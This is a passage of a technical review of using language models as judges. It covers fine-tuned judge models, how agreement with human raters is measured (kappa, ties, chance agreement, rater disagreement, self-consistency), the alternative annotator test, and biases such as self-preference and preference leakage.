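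But JudgeLRM did poorly on tests further from its training data. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested JudgeLRM-7B on four other benchmarks, and it scored below Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from, on three. On JudgeBench it got 55.8%, compared with 57.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning on narrow data can therefore also produce a judge that does poorly outside that data.

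Qian and colleagues built a judge, JudgePanel, from Qwen3-14B. They had several models discuss which of two chatbot answers was better, kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the right verdict, and trained JudgePanel to write the whole discussion by itself. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding the verdict, the quality and efficiency of the discussion, and the format. JudgePanel scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 65.8% for the best 70-billion-parameter judge in the comparison. On RM-Bench, the training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72.3% to 87.5%.

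Two of the critics, Hui Huang and Hongli Zhou, have also built a judge of this type. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) train the judge first on a small set of curated reasoning examples, then with reinforcement learning. They report that it beats both classifiers and other judges that write text.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward that also depends on whether the judge's reasons match human ones, which improved results on JudgeBench by more than 7%. When the reward depended only on the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so the reward has to include the verdict too.

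### Open models without judge training

Any open model that a developer can run offers privacy, low cost and fixed weights, whether or not it was trained as a judge. A fine-tuned judge therefore has to beat general models of its own size as well as compete with the largest ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small general models as judges on eight benchmarks. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts 89.55% of the time when limited to 10 tokens of output, and Phi-4-mini reached 88.22%. Of the 13 models tested with both quick verdicts and longer reasoning, 8 judged mathematics better with quick verdicts, while 8 did better on general tasks when they reasoned.

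Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 37 general models with 5 specialised ones. The models judged whether 534 items, labelled by one person, contained harmful content, personal information, false statements or similar problems. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96. All five specialised models scored lower on average than the general model Qwen2.5-7B, and Biskupski and Kleber conclude that specialised models are unsuitable as general-purpose judges.

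That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Four of the five models are safety filters that flag fixed categories of harmful text, and only the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 is a judge. It had to give yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores from 1 to 5, without the reference answers it relies on, and Biskupski and Kleber acknowledge both handicaps. It was also compared with an unusually good small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the only general model of up to 8 billion parameters to pass their first round of tests. The result is a fair warning about using Prometheus 2 outside its format, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned judges in general.

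Subramanian's experiments suggest that a small judge's main difficulty on JudgeBench questions is working out the right answer, which either reasoning or a reference can supply. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, the general model Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% when it answered immediately and 84.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Without reasoning, Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, scored 66.6% on its own and 88.0% with a reference answer from GPT-5.6. Reasoning is slow, however. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment when reasoning, while the checklist version of Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

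The 84.0% is also well above JudgePanel's 74.5%, although JudgePanel is more than three times as large and was trained to judge. The two scores come from different selections of JudgeBench pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that a specialised judge can fall behind newer general models within months.

### Sending the hard cases to a larger model

A small judge can replace a large one on some questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6. Jev came within 3 points of GPT-6 at 0.36% of the price when the text contained enough to decide the verdict, as with ordinary preferences or claims to check against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on maths, code, logic and expert knowledge, where the judge had to work something out.

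Jev made most of its mistakes when its confidence was low. When the researchers accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to a stronger model, the combination scored 0.9 points above GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new pairs, at 41% of the cost. Subramanian got a similar result on LLMBar, matching Opus 5.5's accuracy on the full set by sending it 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, where more of the verdicts depend on working out the answer, sending it 60% still left the combination 2 points short.

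## What does agreement with human raters show?

Agreement figures for these judges are hard to compare because researchers measure agreement with three different things: human ratings, another model's ratings, and labels that researchers set when they create the text, for example by asking GPT-4 for an answer that deserves a 2. Agreement with another model's ratings shows how well a judge imitates that model. Between them, the four 2023 methods used all three kinds of comparison in their main tests.

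| Method | Human ratings | Another model's ratings | Labels fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | SummEval, Topical-Chat, QAGS | – | – |
| RAGAS | WikiEval, with one item in each pair made worse on purpose | – | – |
| Prometheus | 45 items, MT-Bench preferences | GPT-4's grades on three benchmarks | Feedback Bench |
| JudgeLM | PandaLM test, one person's verdicts | GPT-4's verdicts on 5,000 pairs | – |

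Only a comparison with human ratings directly tests whether a judge agrees with people. JudgeLM's 90% agreement, for instance, is with GPT-4. Labels fixed in advance are most trustworthy when someone can check them, as with answers to maths problems. But even a comparison with human ratings can make a poor judge look good.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose a person and a judge each check 200 answers and approve 180 of them. They both approve 165 answers and both reject 5, so they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. Two raters who approved 90% of answers at random would already agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so

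$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

The low kappa reflects a real failure, because the judge rejected only 5 of the 20 answers that the person rejected. If the judge and the person had each approved half the answers, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Correlation has a different weakness, because it doesn't detect when a judge scores consistently higher or lower than people do. If a person gives four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two never agree, yet Pearson's r is 1, while kappa is −0.23. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore applied both measures to 54 judges. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of those reached the top tier once kappa was taken into account.

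*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared percentage agreement with kappa on a much larger scale, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The judges ran at temperature 0, with reasoning suppressed as far as each provider allowed. On MT-Bench, they matched 79% to 85% of the human verdicts, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

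Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They describe the three verdicts (A wins, B wins, tie) as balanced, so chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The gap probably arises because their percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement. Chance does explain the gap on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of the labels there, which gives the reported kappa of 0.88.

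### Ties

How ties are counted can change an agreement figure more than the choice of judge does. Suppose a person and a model judge compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs both name a winner, and they name the same one in 51. In the other 40 at least one of them declares a tie, and both do so in 14. Their agreement is 85% if pairs with a tie are excluded (51 of 60) and 65% if a tie counts as a third verdict (65 of 100).

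| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie is a verdict like any other | (51 + 14)/100 = 65% |
| Pairs with a tie are left out | 51/60 = 85% |
| A tie agrees with everything | (51 + 40)/100 = 91% |

The first two rows are close to the real figures for MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes on the first part of each question, and on 85% of the 859 votes in which neither declared a tie. These figures imply that when at least one declared a tie, both did only about a third of the time.

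Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look more reliable than they are. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the order of the two answers was swapped, so leaving out ties removes many of a judge's least reliable verdicts. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83% when ties were left out. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%.

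Counting a tie as agreement with any verdict is even worse, because a judge that always declared a tie would score 100%. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports agreement between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with no human ratings involved, both with and without this rule. In one comparison, the rule raised agreement from 30.5% to 86.5%.

Some judges declare too few ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with a method that scores answers by the key facts, or "nuggets", they contain. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of comparisons a tie. It picked the same winner as people more often than the nugget method did (2,298 times vs. 1,862), but it also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 vs. 817). A developer who would rather have no verdict than a wrong one might prefer the nugget method.

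### Good averages, poor single verdicts

Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions, and people prefer chatbot A's answer on 60 of them. A metric also prefers A on 60 questions, but it picks those questions at random. The metric's win rate for A is exactly right, yet its expected agreement with people on single questions is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

A developer could use this metric to correctly identify A as the better chatbot, but it would be useless for deciding which of two answers to show a customer.

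GPT-4's win rates for the six models in MT-Bench closely matched those from human raters. On individual comparisons, even with ties excluded, its agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The overall 85% agreement therefore depends on the mix of models, which ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Agreement will probably be nearer 70% when comparing two versions of the same product.

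### Easy questions

Brabant warns that a metric tested on only one system may just reflect which questions are easy. For example, a metric could look only at the question and give a high score if it is easy.

| | Easy question 1 | Easy question 2 | Hard question 1 | Hard question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, system A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Human score, system B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
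| Metric, either system | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.50 |

The metric's correlation with the human scores is 0.95 for system A and 0.96 for system B. But it gives both systems the same score on every question, so it can't show that people prefer A. This problem would not have appeared in a study of system A alone. A low correlation in such a study still rules out a metric for the quality being measured.

Brabant recommends testing at least two systems. Researchers can then correlate the metric with human scores across the systems' answers to each question and average the correlations. G-Eval's SummEval correlations work this way, with 16 summaries of each article. Comparing two answers to the same question, as RAGAS and JudgeLM did, also removes the effect of question difficulty. Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 pools answers to different questions, so part of it could reflect how hard the questions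 were.

### When people disagree with each other

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other (81%), but this doesn't mean it judged better.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it can pick the majority's answer every time. Suppose each person picks the more popular answer with probability 0.9. Two people then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time. On MT-Bench, people agreed with each other 81% of the time, so by the same calculation the best possible judge would reach at most about 89%. GPT-4 reached 85%, though on a somewhat different set of votes.

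Some of the disagreements may have been mistakes or close calls. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. But GPT-4's explanations may simply have been persuasive.

The low kappas of 2026 also look better when compared with how often people disagree. With ties included, two people agreed 63% of the time on the first part of the MT-Bench questions and 67% on the second. If chance agreement is one third, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.44 and 0.50. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested scored 0.38 to 0.51, so they agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. MT-Bench can therefore do little to distinguish between good judges.

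JudgeBench's labels depend on which answer is correct, and it separates the same judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Their order also changes, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench and MiniMax M2.7 rising from 17th to 5th. A judge's rank for predicting preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well it identifies correct answers.

### More than one defensible rating

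*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when even a single rater may find two ratings defensible but must choose one. For example, a comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If a person and a judge model would both accept either rating, but the person chooses "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic", the test records a disagreement even though both accept the same ratings.

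Forcing raters to choose one label also hides which other labels they would have accepted. Suppose people label 30 of 100 comments toxic and 70 not toxic, but would also have accepted "toxic" for 30% of those 70. Then they would accept "toxic" for 51 comments in total. A moderator who wants to remove all of them needs a judge that finds 51, but the judge that best matches the forced choices finds only 30. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the full sets of acceptable ratings can't be recovered from forced choices alone, unless the instructions include an option such as "maybe" for these cases.

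An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for a single rating and for all ratings it considered reasonable. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the single ratings people were forced to choose, and Mistral Small came second to last. When models were compared against all the ratings people would accept, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's moderation decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones. The final version covers nine models and puts the largest loss at 31%.

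However, Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human sets of acceptable ratings. They had only the forced choices, so they assumed various probabilities that a rater would also have accepted the other answer. Their results show how badly a developer could choose, but not how often this happens. In any case, the problem takes little effort to fix. If raters can't be given a "maybe" option, developers can collect both kinds of rating for some of the items. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to choose nearly as well as with complete data.

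### Twenty datasets and two panels

The broadest comparison with human ratings is JUDGE-BENCH. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on its 20 datasets, which contain more than 70,000 items. The models received the same instructions as the human raters, where these were available, and had to answer without explaining. If a model gave no valid answer, the team substituted a random one.

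GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categories and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scores. Llama-3.1-70B was close behind at 0.28 and 0.43. The results behind these averages vary enormously. The last column of the table shows how well a single human rater agrees with the combined ratings of the group.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
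| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS, factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| NewsRoom, quality of summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| WMT 2020, English-to-German translation | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Topical-Chat, graded qualities | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| DICES-990, safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the human figure an upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeds it on recipes. This is possible because a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Refusals can't explain the negative kappa for safety, because the random verdicts substituted for them pull kappa towards zero. GPT-4o's actual verdicts must have disagreed with the human ones more often than chance would predict.

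GPT-4o's 0.26 on Topical-Chat is also far below the 0.588 that Liu and colleagues reported for G-Eval with the older GPT-4. G-Eval used prompts written for a model and averaged 20 scores, so a model's result with one prompt is weak evidence of how it would do with another. Chain of thought, worked examples and paraphrased prompts gave no consistent improvement across the JUDGE-BENCH datasets.

On graded scores, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the difference in agreement may come from the tasks.

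*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) avoided that problem and found the opposite. SummEval contains separate ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. Scores from Qwen2.5-32B correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on which quality was rated, but with the crowd workers' at only 0.03 to 0.07.

The experts' own ratings predicted the crowd workers' no better than the judge's did (0.01 to 0.07), so the judge did not cause the low agreement. The crowd workers weren't answering at random either, since each one's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.61 with the average of the other four. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it, so they can't help anyone choose a summariser. Narayanan could not identify the cause. The experts also followed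 a different procedure, in which they saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

The choice of human raters matters far more here than the choice of judge model. G-Eval's correlations of about 0.5 on SummEval are with experts' ratings, and they would probably have been close to zero with the crowd workers' ratings.

### Does a judge agree with itself?

Before comparing a judge with human raters, one can check whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores vary between runs, and that in the worst cases they are almost arbitrary. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation in more detail with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.

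On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. The verdict never changed for about three in ten pairs, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The median share was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Two runs contradict each other more often than these figures suggest. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, the minority share is 20%, but two runs differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A majority vote is more consistent, picking A 90% of the time with three runs and 99% with 11. On Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. However, voting only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

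These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality. The judges gave the two sets average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so position bias may explain some of the changes in verdict. At a temperature of 0, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

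Unstable scores also limit how well a judge can agree with any other rater. If a share R of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences between texts and the rest is noise, the scores' correlation with any other ratings can't exceed √R. Yagubyan found an R of about 0.58 for single scores from GPT-4o-mini, which caps the correlation at 0.76. Averaging five scores would raise the cap to 0.93. The cap would also be higher for answers that differ more in quality.

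A judge can give the same verdict each time and still judge poorly. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times at a temperature of 0. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges in this test, with a reliability of 0.99 on MT-Bench. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

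### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

Most studies report an agreement figure and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts:

1. Set one annotator aside, say Anna.
2. For each text, check how closely Anna's rating matches those of the remaining annotators, and how closely the model's rating does.
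3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as Anna, and ρ_h, the share on which Anna does at least as well as the model. A draw counts towards both.
4. Test statistically whether ρ_f > ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. If so, the model wins against Anna.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

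Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This allowance can change the result. Suppose the model does better than Anna on 18 of 100 texts, worse on 22, and equally well on 60. Then ρ_f is 0.78 and ρ_h is 0.82. The gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is significantly smaller than 0.2, and the model wins against Anna even though she did better more often. It would not have won with ε at zero.

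Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a single annotator. Calderon and colleagues describe a win as an advantage for the model once cost is considered, which readers can easily mistake for better judgment. The same caution applies to ρ_f, which they average over annotators to compare models. In this example ρ_f is 0.78, but draws account for 0.60 of that.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least five of the six passed on two sets of restaurant reviews and on a task about climate articles. None passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval.

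The failure on MT-Bench doesn't show that the model is worse than the annotators, so it need not contradict the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than they agree with each other. The test data had only about 82 pairs per annotator and two ratings per pair, so there was usually just one other person to compare with. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated only 10 pairs each, which made the separate tests so weak that the paper dropped the pass mark and reported only the average advantage.

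Another weakness appears on SummEval, where Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the human ratings (0.12) but the highest average ρ_f (0.62). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) and a ρ_f of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings and offer a modified test for such data. When most texts deserve the same score, a judge that nearly always gives that score will be close to the annotators' scores without distinguishing good texts from bad.

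Passing the test justifies using the model instead of hiring one more annotator of the same kind, for the same task and similar texts. It doesn't show that the annotators are right. A model can pass easily if they are careless, which is why Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the annotators agree. The test also doesn't rule out that the model's errors favour one system over another, because it only counts how often the model matches the other annotators.

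Trying many judges also makes it easier to find one that passes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But only 42% of the 5,787 attempts passed, and with about 56 attempts per criterion, some probably passed by luck. Anyone who picks the best combination this way should test it again on new answers before relying on it.

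## Which biases do these judges have, and can they be corrected?

Bias is error that depends on something other than quality, such as which model wrote an answer, where the answer appears in the prompt or how long it is. Unlike random mistakes, it doesn't average out over many answers, so a judge that usually agrees with people can still rank the worse of two chatbots higher.

To measure a bias, researchers vary one of these things and keep quality fixed as far as they can.

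| Bias | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Position | Verdicts on the same two answers in both orders |
| Length | How often the longer answer wins, before and after making the lengths equal |
| Self-preference | A judge's rating of its own answer and other judges' ratings of that answer |
| Preference leakage | Two judges' ratings of a model that trained on text from one of them |

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because swapping two answers can't change which is better. Length and authorship biases are harder to measure, because longer answers often contain more information and strong models often write better answers.

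### Human summaries and GPT-3.5 summaries

Liu and colleagues checked G-Eval for bias using an existing set of news articles that both freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had summarised. They split the pairs of summaries into three groups, according to whether annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or rated them equal. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where annotators had preferred the human summaries. The gaps were small, since all the averages lay between 3.75 and 4.00.

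Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second is that a model may use the same criteria to judge summaries as to write them.

The low agreement also weakens the test, because a verdict that the human summary is better may reflect little more than one annotator's taste, and the GPT-3.5 summary may be just as good. The judge was also a different model from GPT-3.5, so the result could show a preference for the GPT family but not self-preference in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues call the study preliminary.

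### Do models recognise their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with those of the other models and of people. They found a bias toward the models' own summaries without using human ratings, by checking whether the models' probabilities were consistent. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.3, so that the two add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

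GPT-4 could pick out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from human ones. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose as their accuracy did. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove this. When they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. This effect was clear on only one of the two news datasets.

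### Bias or better answers?

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, coding and multiple-choice questions, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that solved more of the problems preferred themselves more often, and Chen and colleagues conclude that this preference is mostly legitimate in strong models. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

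Both figures are consistent with a judge that nearly always picks its own answer. Suppose a strong model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and picks its own answer every time. Then 95% of its choices are legitimate, even though it also picks all five of its wrong answers. The high share of legitimate choices therefore mainly reflects how good the model is at maths.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, in which case it may misjudge the question whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose that one. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. The table gives some of their results as average probabilities.

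| Judge and dataset | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The last row is from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary test. It shows no excess preference for GPT-4's own summaries, but the rerun used only 59 examples. Overall, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier studies to judges' uncertainty on hard questions and leave 10.4% as possible bias.

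That average understates the problem for some judges because it includes others, like GPT-4 in the last row, whose negative differences count as reductions of more than 100% and offset the positive ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, about a third of the apparent self-preference of the two largest models in the table remained after the control. Developers usually pick strong models as judges, so these cases matter most to them.

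The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the control, found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and that Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned.

### Self-preference in current models

Most of those judges date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care, then ranked all eight answers from best (1) to worst (8) without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the rank bias is the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the judge that wrote it:

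$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

r_kj is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer. All the judges rank the same text, so the quality of an answer doesn't count as bias. The first two columns of the table follow from the published win rates and rank biases. The last column gives the same comparison for scores from 0 to 5. A positive value means that a judge scores its own answers higher than the other judges do.

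| Judge | Rank it gives itself | Rank from the others | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
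| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Comparing scores instead of ranks would hide this bias in GPT-5.6 Terra. It gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them far higher, probably because it scores every answer strictly.

Ansari and colleagues point out that the size of the bias doesn't follow the quality of the answers, but Claude Opus 5 had almost no room for a larger bias. The other judges already ranked its answers second on average, and it ranked them first nearly every time. The Qwen results are weaker evidence of self-preference than the paper suggests. The other judges ranked Qwen's answers near 7, so Qwen would appear to favor itself even if it ranked at random, which would place its own answers at 4.5 on average. Noise can't explain the results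 for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, because it would push their better-than-average answers down.

Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Naming the author of each answer lowered it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200. The judges therefore favour their own answers even without being told who wrote them. Shared taste, Liu and colleagues' second explanation, would produce the same pattern. There are no ratings from doctors yet, so nobody knows whether a judge's ratings or those of the other seven judges were more medically accurate.

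Self-preference varies from judge to judge. In *UDA (2025)*, some judges rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, and some up to 38% lower. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-120b showed no overall preference for its own summaries. Anyone using a judge therefore has to test it for self-preference.

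### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged comparisons between the trained models.

The leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60% of comparisons between the two students. GPT-4o's student then has a win rate of 60% with GPT-4o as judge and 40% with Gemini, which averages to 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%.

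| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The problem appears only in the pairs that include Gemini, although Li and colleagues call it widespread. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may write too similarly for either to favor its own student.

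Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the teacher was also the judge, 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series of the same family. The score was still 19% to 22% when the training text came from a model that had itself learned from the judge, so the preference can pass through an intermediate model.

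Prometheus and JudgeLM both learned to judge from GPT-4 and may have picked up its preferences. If so, they may overrate the many chatbots trained on text from GPT models, and testing their agreement with GPT-4 would not reveal the problem. JudgeLM also started from Vicuna, which Li and colleagues list among the models trained on GPT-4's output. Li and colleagues tested neither judge, so the possibility of this bias is inferred from their results.

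The evidence for leakage on public leaderboards is suggestive at best, because it covers only four models. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracies from 30% to 53%. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had distinct styles. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. This supports the idea that judges respond to familiar style without needing to recognise the author.

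Correcting for leakage was harder in a test with human labels. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer from a related model than one from an unrelated model. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt, 18.3 with a modified prompt, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers and 15.6 with a chain of thought. Adjusting the judge's output with a separate set of examples lowered the difference to 7.3 points.

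*LLM-Evaluation Tropes (2025)* recommends reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. This prevents direct self-preference, but overlapping training data may still give different families similar preferences.

### Position

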